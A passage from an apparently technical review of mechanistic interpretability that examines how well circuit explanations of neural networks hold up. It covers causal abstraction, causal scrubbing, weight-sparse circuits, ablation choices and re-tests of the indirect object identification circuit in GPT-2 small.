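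The evidence mostly favours the hypothesis that networks represent causal variables linearly, but it is hard to interpret. Most searches for causal variables in language models use linear maps, so it isn't surprising that they have found linear representations. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite a non-linear case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's size. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, which may be compatible with the hypothesis because a linear subspace can have more than one dimension.

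The Pythia results seem to support the linear hypothesis, because IIA with linear maps rose when the model learned the task and IIA with the large RevNet did not. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may learn part of the task too. Researchers also dispute whether swaps in a linear subspace can change the output through pathways that are normally inactive.

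Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorize the answers, so its accuracy may show little about the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Only the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task counts as evidence. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, applied the idea to causal abstraction.

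One possible control for an alignment map is a made-up algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. If the map fits this algorithm as well as it fits the real hypothesis, the map is too flexible. An unrestricted map always fails this check because, by the theorem, it fits both perfectly. The copy model happened to provide such a control for the ten-layer RevNet, which passed. A control can rule out some maps, but the researcher still has to choose the made-up algorithm and decide how large a difference in fit is enough.

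A random-network baseline applies the same map to an untrained copy of the network and compares the IIA. For the eight-layer RevNet and the largest Pythia model, the difference between the trained and untrained networks was close to zero, so the high IIA after training isn't evidence of what the model learned. With the linear map, the difference was clear. This baseline is probably the most useful check, because it is easy to run and doesn't require a theory of how networks encode information. But a difference shows only that training made the algorithm easier to find. A rival algorithm might show the same difference, so the baseline alone isn't enough to decide between them.

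Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, but only if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. The RevNets generalized to sentences they had not seen, so an ordinary test set did not reveal the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test set was low, apparently because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Changing the names is an obvious test here because the IOI algorithm should not depend on particular names. The formalism has no general rule for what should vary between training and testing.

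### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the map would not make explanations unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Its main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The paper treats two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

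They started from circuits, as informal accounts do. They deleted every possible set of neurons and connections and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading passed if each neuron's gate gave the right value whenever the gates before it did. An average of 535.8 readings per circuit passed, or 45,543 in total.

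They then started from algorithms, as causal abstraction does. They wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network. These placements use ordinary neurons with no learned rotation, so a rule that allowed only linear maps would not exclude them.

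As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had just one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, though beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

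The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. If a network has redundant neurons, moving a gate from one to another counts as a new and incompatible explanation, although most researchers would call it a variant. XOR can also be computed in unusually many ways, and the researchers list 56 suitable formulas. The more serious result is that two different algorithms both reached 100% IIA in the same network. IIA compares only outputs, and the paper suggests that fuller versions of causal abstraction, which require a causal reason for leaving a component out, could reduce the number of acceptable explanations. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one.

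Many circuit papers claim to say how a network computes something, and a second algorithm with the same score is a problem for that claim. It may not be a problem if an explanation only needs to predict or control behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers this pragmatic reply, which allows several explanations to be good at once. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics on similar grounds.

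The choice of inputs can also hide an outright mistake. Suppose a network has two inputs, and its output copies the first one through an intermediate neuron. The second input feeds a neuron with no outgoing connections. A researcher tests the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and proposes a high-level model in which an input variable sets an intermediate variable, which sets the output. The researcher aligns the intermediate and output variables correctly, but aligns the input variable with the network's second input.

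On both inputs, setting the intermediate variable to 0 or 1 has the predicted effect, and all the translated values match. The commuting condition holds for these interventions, so the problem is not limited to IIA. But the account is wrong about which input is the cause. On the input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 but the network outputs 1, which exposes the error. Changing only the second input would expose it too, but that creates a combination the claim excludes.

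The researcher could limit the account to cases where both inputs are equal. All its predictions would then be correct, but it would still name the wrong cause. Some people may be satisfied with this, since an explanation of typical behaviour can be useful even if it fails on unusual inputs. I think the condition helps, but mainly because readers can learn from it what the researcher never varied.

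IOI has a similar ambiguity. In the standard sentences, the repeated name always belongs to the giver, so a model that avoids the repeated name produces the same answers as a model that avoids the giver's name. Wang and colleagues caused errors by repeating "Mary", which counts against the second model because Mary was still not the giver.

### When an implementation claim explains something

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before anyone tested neural networks for it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then implementing a computation is trivially easy. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger argument than Putnam's and Searle's because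 its maps meet causal requirements of this kind.

Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction, and his co-authors are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, however complicated, rather than narrow the definition. In principle, such a map would give a researcher full control over the high-level variables, including changing one without changing the others. But they deny that every true implementation claim explains much.

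They also note that these maps were hard to learn, even with reversible networks (RevNets). That is true of the copy model, but the RevNets did well for the two equality models, so difficulty of learning is a weak defence.

Their better argument concerns generalization. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, but they usually want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training. Most tasks also have no exact boundary. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child uses a general variable for sameness, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the variable represented sameness only within a narrower set of objects.

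For a network, this means that new inputs must set the internal variable correctly without a new alignment map. Geiger and colleagues expect this to happen when the encoding is native to how the network works, but not when a researcher has to construct it with a complicated map. They cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task. One such task asks whether a price lies between two others, and the variants change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

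This reply seems to me the most convincing, because a hypothesis can fail such a test and the failure would be informative. But "native" has no formal definition here, and Geiger and colleagues concede that the right restrictions on maps may differ between kinds of systems and tasks. They add that researchers need to understand how a system learns, which the definition of implementation leaves out. The commuting condition defines an abstraction, but researchers need other evidence to decide which abstractions are worth believing.

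### Whether informal accounts escape

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues usually doesn't apply to informal circuit accounts, because they have no learned alignment map. Wang and colleagues, for example, patched whole heads and checked the name movers' weights without fitting anything. The weight check is good evidence of a kind that IIA doesn't use.

Patching whole attention heads assumes that heads are the right units, which is a stronger assumption than the linear one. If a variable is spread across several heads, or one head carries two variables, the patch will mix variables together. The S-inhibition heads, for example, carry both a name signal and a position signal.

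Non-uniqueness also affects informal accounts. The 85 XOR circuits and their thousands of readings came from the procedure that informal accounts follow, but with a stricter check on each reading than a description in words normally gets. The example with two equal inputs applies too, since a researcher who never varies two features separately can't tell which one a component responds to, whether the account is in prose or a causal model.

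Prose descriptions are also flexible, since a phrase such as "detects the repeated name" can cover a range of results and its author can stretch it to fit new ones. A researcher can fit an alignment map to a network with random weights to see how well it would have fitted anyway, but can't run this check on a phrase.

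## Tests on small networks with the hypothesis written down first

Researchers can check a verbal explanation more thoroughly when the network is small enough to inspect every part. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewrote verbal explanations of two such networks as formal hypotheses. They then tested each hypothesis with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right.

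### A network that checks parentheses

The first network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads up to 40 parentheses and classifies them as balanced, as in (()), or unbalanced, as in )(. It classifies 99.99% of random sequences correctly. Redwood's researchers had already analyzed the network and had an explanation in words.

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that, reading from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. The sequence `)(` passes the count test but fails the horizon test at the first step.

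In the informal account, head 0.0 computes, for each position, the proportion of opening parentheses from that position to the end of the sequence. The MLPs in the first two layers turn these proportions into pass or fail results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 bring the result of the count test to the position where the network gives its answer, along with a check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

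The first formal hypothesis covered only the last step and left out the check on the first parenthesis. It let the researchers swap the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 between sequences with the same count result, and head 2.1's output between sequences with the same horizon result.

They scored each hypothesis by the loss recovered. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over sequences. It is close to zero if the network is confident and right, and large if it is confident and wrong. The score is

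loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

The untouched network (100%) had a loss of 0.0003, and the network with shuffled answers (0%) had a loss of 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the check on the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
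| Also says how the count result comes from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead says that the horizon test happens separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected formula for the proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed parts together, with the corrected formula | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding the check on the first parenthesis to the hypothesis raised the score from 88% to 93%. The researchers already knew about this check, so scrubbing only confirmed it. They also admit that the 88% alone would not have shown them that anything was missing. The count test usually gives the same result with or without the check, and scrubbing barely lowers the score when a hypothesis uses a feature that closely tracks the real one.

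The test was more useful for the horizon condition. According to the informal account, head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over the parentheses to the right. If so, replacing head 2.1's input at each position with input from a different sequence that had the same horizon result there should have had little effect on the score. Instead, the score fell to 77%, and the scrubbed network classified far too many sequences as unbalanced. Head 0.0 also puts some attention on parentheses to the left, so the input at a position can reflect an imbalance elsewhere even if that position passes the horizon test. The replacement inputs were drawn independently for up to 40 positions, so at least one was likely to reflect such an imbalance, and one was enough to change the network's answer.

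Correcting the formula for this leftward attention raised the score to 84%. The researchers also found, by looking at which replacements did the most damage, that the marker at the end of the sequence carries information about the last parenthesis. The inaccuracy in describing head 0.0 as attending "roughly evenly over the parentheses to the right" became visible only because the formal hypothesis relied on that description at every position. The description is a fair one, and few readers would have objected to it.

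Small errors also added up. The two detailed parts had losses of 0.53 and 0.68 when tested separately and 1.22 when tested together. The 72% for the combined hypothesis is therefore a better measure of how well the researchers understood the whole computation than the 93% for its last step.

One hypothesis scored higher after the researchers made it more specific, which should have made it harder to satisfy. They divided head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew these from different sequences, which raised the score from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the gain was spurious because mixing the terms had diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The hypothesis also allowed them to draw all the terms from one sequence, which would have returned the score to 77%. They suggest adding an adversary that can choose the most damaging replacements a hypothesis permits.

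### The zero point of the scale

The percentages in the parentheses study look high partly because the zero point has such a high loss. Shuffling leaves the network as confident as before but often wrong, which the loss penalizes heavily. About 26% of the test sequences balance, so a rule that always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57. It would score 87% on the study's scale, almost the same as the first hypothesis and well above the combined one. If this rule were the zero point, the first hypothesis would score 9%, the improved version 48% and the combined hypothesis −113%.

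The researchers later wrote that they probably should have included the comparison with a constant answer. They still think the combined hypothesis is meaningful, because the scrubbed network stays very confident and they expect that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant answer. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time under the combined hypothesis, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

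The effect of head 0.0 on the count result shows how compressed the scale is. The hypothesis that described its role recovered 88%. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on those paths with its output on a random sequence, the network still recovered 84%. They call the difference significant, but a central step in the explanation changed recovery by only four percentage points.

Even the hypothesis that scored 93% contains a claim the researchers had reason to doubt. Before any scrubbing, they had plotted each head's estimated effect on the answer. Head 2.0 treated about half the sequences that failed only the horizon test as unbalanced, although under the hypothesis it shouldn't have been able to detect them. The researchers have some evidence that head 1.1, which the hypothesis omits, passes this information along. An ordinary plot therefore showed a gap in the hypothesis that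 would be easy to miss given a high score on the formal test.

### Induction heads in a two-layer language model

The second network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, behave like induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If the text contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head finds the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

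The usual explanation has two steps. A previous-token head in the first layer records at "ley" that the token before it was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to "ley" because of this record and copies it to the output.

Chan and colleagues stated their hypothesis as three claims about what the induction heads use. The heads' queries should depend only on the current token, their keys only on the previous-token head, and their values only on the token being copied. They tested each claim by replacing activations on the paths that shouldn't matter if the claim was true with activations from an unrelated text.

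The reference points for loss recovered were different this time. The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens the researchers chose, after which induction tends to help, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads on unrelated text. These losses count as 100% and 0%, so the score covers only what the induction heads contribute. If the researchers had used shuffled outputs as the zero point, every hypothesis would probably have scored close to 100%, because even completely scrambling the induction heads' input adds only 0.053 to the loss. A 35% in this study is therefore not comparable to a 93% in the parentheses study.

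| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include every first-layer head's average attention to the relevant position | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Keep four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
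| 5. As 4, but allow exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple explanation recovered only 35% and was weakest on the queries. It leaves out an effect of the first-layer heads, which often attend to the current token and so change its representation predictably. The induction heads use the changed representation, and adding this effect to the explanation raised the score to 62%.

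For the second refinement, the researchers considered that an induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens match, as "D" and "urs" both do in "Dursley". Earlier work had suggested this kind of matching. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens brought the score to 76%.

The researchers then found that three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, attend to earlier copies of the current token as well as to the token itself. Averaging over texts obscures this because the copies appear in different places. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact gave 91%, the highest score in the series, but left all four unexplained. The fourth hypothesis explains the first three. First-layer heads in this model receive the same information from a copy of a token as from the token itself, so their output should be nearly the same if they attend only to the current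 position. This hypothesis scored 86%, and the researchers preferred it because it permits more replacements and is therefore a riskier claim.

The last refinement raised the score to 89%. It concerns the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. The researchers listed cases where the head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or a quotation mark, and treated them all as interchangeable. They knew this was partly wrong, because the head attends two tokens back after "a" but to the previous token when the current token is "to".

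The failed test showed that the induction heads use several routes through the first layer, while the verbal account names only one. Some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads already had some idea of this. When the Redwood team described the experiment to them, they guessed roughly the right score for the simple explanation. Scrubbing measured how far the account fell short and helped the researchers find which parts of it were responsible.

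But the formal hypotheses specify little of the algorithm. Each high-level variable stores whatever the corresponding part of the network computes, so the hypothesis is only that certain paths don't matter. The 89% is evidence about where the induction heads get their information. It doesn't test whether they use that information to copy a token, which is the part of the verbal account that explains the behaviour.

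In both studies, only the early hypotheses came before the results. The researchers adjusted the later ones after seeing which replacements did damage and tested them on the same kind of text or sequence. This is a reasonable way to improve an explanation, but a final score of 89% would be stronger evidence if it came from a new network or a new type of input.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

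In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task to a fixed standard. A node could be a single neuron or a single channel inside an attention head, so it was much smaller than a head. The algorithm mean-ablated all other nodes, fixing each at its average over the training data. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

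One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string.

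Unlike in Redwood's work, the algorithm found the circuits first and the researchers described them afterwards. They described circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. Still, one description led to a successful prediction. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the same kind of evidence as the errors Wang and colleagues caused by adding a second "Mary", and it needed no formal model.

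### Two conditions and a weaker test

Gao and colleagues validated the circuits with two mean-ablation tests. Ablating everything except the circuit preserved performance on the task, and ablating only the circuit severely reduced it. The second test guards against circuits that can do the task but that the model doesn't need.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits nearly matched or exceeded the network's prediction. Ablating those neurons left a median of 12% of the predicted word's probability, but in five cases more than 20% remained, and for some prompts other pathways supported the same word. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

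In an appendix, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They divide that standard into two conditions:

1. If two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. Suppose a neuron is above some threshold exactly when a variable contains a string. Any value above the threshold that the neuron normally takes should then work equally well.
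2. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, any value it takes on the training data should be an acceptable replacement.

The circuits met the first condition for some tasks but not consistently. Gao and colleagues tested this by restricting each node to two values and measuring how much performance fell. Many circuits still worked, but some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. In the bracket task, one node has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A researcher can understand such a node, but "active when inside a list" would not fully describe it.

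They replaced the second condition with mean ablation, which is strictly weaker because it tests one value per node instead of the whole range. In early experiments, the full condition had been much harder to satisfy. They defend the substitution against three objections from Chan and colleagues:

| Objection to mean ablation | Reply from Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It can produce activations that never occur naturally | This matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help |
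| Its effect on the score is unpredictable | It probably makes scores noisier and worse on average, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is |
| It removes variation that the model may need | Ablating the circuit destroys performance, which makes a serious problem of this kind less likely |

They also argue that mean ablation recovers circuits more completely than activation patching between paired prompts does. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation can detect that part because names vary across the training data.

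### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The first reply in the table is the weakest. Unnatural activations may usually hurt performance, but a pruning algorithm searches for combinations of them that help. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories, provides good evidence that this happens. The replication mostly reproduced the main result and found small, readable circuits, but the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsensical task.

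In the nonsense task, the correct continuation of "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and with a woman's name it was "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes performed this task with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size did distinguish the two tasks. But a reader who saw only the 30-node circuit and its accuracy would have had no reason to doubt the circuit.

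Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the network was pruned away. One node identified questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In both cases, a description based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong about the full model.

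The next experiment tested generalization with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

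These results do not directly refute OpenAI's circuits. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Its author thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it would have required about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The author blames the pruning rather than sparse training for the results. He or she sees causal scrubbing as a promising basis for a better test, though it may be too strict.

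A comment on the post proposes a test to distinguish the two. An adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, trying to make performance as bad as possible. A circuit that works only because the errors from many ablated nodes cancel out should fail this test. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Redwood's researchers had proposed an adversary for the parentheses network for a similar reason.

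### From small networks to larger ones

Wrong details are easier to catch in small networks, but the results don't show that larger networks work the same way. Testing larger networks through sparse training would take a lot of computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

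They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represented the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent the quotation mark in related ways. They are weak evidence that ordinary models develop the same circuits on their own, because the maps were trained to make the two models correspond.

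Researchers can also choose the process that generates the training data, so that they know the correct high-level description in advance. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) does this with sequences produced by hidden states, and compares the trained transformer with an untrained one. But knowing the process doesn't determine which variables the network should contain. The visible sequence usually leaves the hidden state uncertain, so even an ideal predictor could at best store the probabilities of the possible states. A hypothesis that assigned the true state to part of the network would then be wrong, even though it described the data correctly.

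## Re-tests of the indirect object identification circuit and other published circuits

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit while working at Redwood Research. He ran the connections inside the circuit on the original sentence and all other connections on a sentence with the same template but different names. If the circuit diagram was complete, the other connections would carry no information needed for the task, and the logit difference would remain.

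In his first experiment, he left the MLPs free on every path because the paper had not studied them. The logit difference fell to 50% of its original value, compared with 87% in the paper's faithfulness test. In the second, he let MLPs prepare some of the heads' inputs but allowed only direct connections between one circuit head and the next. The logit difference fell to 22%.

These results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 sentences, so the averages are uncertain by only about six points, and chance doesn't explain the gap from 87%. The spread suggests that the scrubbed model chose the wrong name on some sentences. He did not know why, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small.

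He gave two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. First, resampling ablation does more damage here than the paper's mean ablation. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths, while the paper's test selected heads. In the paper's test, an induction head keeps its normal output at the second "John", and that output is available to every later component, including the name movers. The circuit has no direct connection from induction heads to name movers, so scrubbing corrupts that input to the name movers.

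Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought based on the 87%, but that the result was not low enough to seriously question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, and that many other paths also matter but have no short description.

This tested the circuit diagram without a high-level model. Variengien's hypothesis assigned no variables to the heads, and every circuit head received the original sentence. The score would still be 50% if the three-step algorithm were wrong. Resampling ablation on individual paths would have given the same result without the theory of causal abstraction.

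### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues had already found that results depend heavily on how heads are ablated. In an early version of their work, they replaced each ablated head's output with its average over ordinary IOI sentences. These sentences all repeat a name, so the average still carried that information, and removing the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

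Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. The methods differed in whether the researchers ablated whole components or single connections between them, what they replaced the ablated parts with, and whether they treated token positions separately.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. With mean ablation and the token positions from the paper, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated.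 Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

These results support Variengien's first reason for the gap but complicate his second. Testing at a finer level removes more of the model, but here it raised the score, presumably because some of the removed connections had been lowering the logit difference. Unlike causal scrubbing, Miller and colleagues' tests did not cover full paths from input to output, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore can't say how much of Variengien's gap came from using paths.

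A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first, as Wang and colleagues did. If the researcher computes a percentage for each sentence and then averages, the score is 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gives a substantially higher score for IOI. They also found that, although the circuit matches the model on average, its scores for individual sentences vary widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

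Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the ablation method. The docstring circuit, which completes the description of a Python function by naming its next argument, scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling when Miller and colleagues ablated connections. The accuracy of a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays also depended heavily on the method, partly because resampling inserts activations from an athlete in a different sport. This pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while mean ablation only removes information. The original researchers were also trying to find where recall happens and did not claim to have the full circuit.

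To see whether one method was correct, Miller and colleagues studied small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known code. One of them computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. The connection from the input to its attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which preserves it. Three automatic discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the reference circuits with the same kind of ablation as the algorithms used.

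The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation as well as the task. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include the components that make the model output a name at all, while one found with mean ablation need not include them. A formal abstraction claim has to specify its interventions, so a researcher making one would have to choose the ablation in advance. But Miller and colleagues found this dependence using ordinary ablations, and a paper can state its ablation method without a causal model. Practice may be converging a little. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues defines a sufficient circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour when every connection outside it carries activations from a corrupted run.

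### Statistical tests and worst cases

Researchers also need to know whether a score is better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three strict tests to six circuits, two from Tracr networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks. These four cover IOI, docstrings, induction, and "greater-than", in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

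- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on roughly half of all inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers added to it.

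Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that performs very slightly worse than the model on every input fails it. But a circuit passes equivalence or independence if the data do not show a violation, and the paper did not measure how often the tests miss real violations.

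The circuits did better on easier tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four trained circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. Strangely, for IOI and greater-than, resampling the circuit did more damage than resampling the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, and the paper concludes that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

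In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which circuits fail badly. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ.

| Circuit | Strict tests passed | Connections that can go without loss of faithfulness | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
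|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Independence, minimality | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Docstring | Minimality | A small subset | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | None | About 50% | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | None | About 20% | 5.15 | 14.64 |

The two studies rank the circuits differently. The greater-than circuit failed every strict test and contains many unnecessary connections, but it had the smallest divergences. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. Its worst inputs were easy to explain, because a normal sentence with a late year such as 94 allows few completions, while a corrupted sentence with the year 01 allows almost any.

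The inputs on which the IOI circuit did worst often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. If they are right, a circuit could score well on average and still lack part of the mechanism. The dataset contained only eight objects, so there may be other failures of this kind.

The size of the IOI divergences counts less against the circuit than it might seem to, because KL divergence compares predictions over the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the choice between two names. The corrupted sentences could also differ in object and place, which they don't in the usual test, so the ablation removed more than information about names. The pattern of romantic objects is better evidence against the circuit because it points to something specific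 that the account omits.

Neither study used a high-level model. The strict tests needed statistics and random circuits for comparison, and the search for worst cases needed only to summarize the results of an ordinary ablation experiment differently.

### Sentences on which the stated algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm itself in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" before the last clause of a standard sentence, so that both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model, but not on the circuit alone.

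| Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The model got worse as "Mary" was repeated, but the circuit did not. With three mentions, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the model's. The circuit supposedly runs the three-step algorithm, yet it did very well on sentences that the algorithm cannot solve.

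Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads at the second "John", because that is where a name repeats in the standard sentences. The test ablates the corresponding connections from all other words, including the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which reveals the answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

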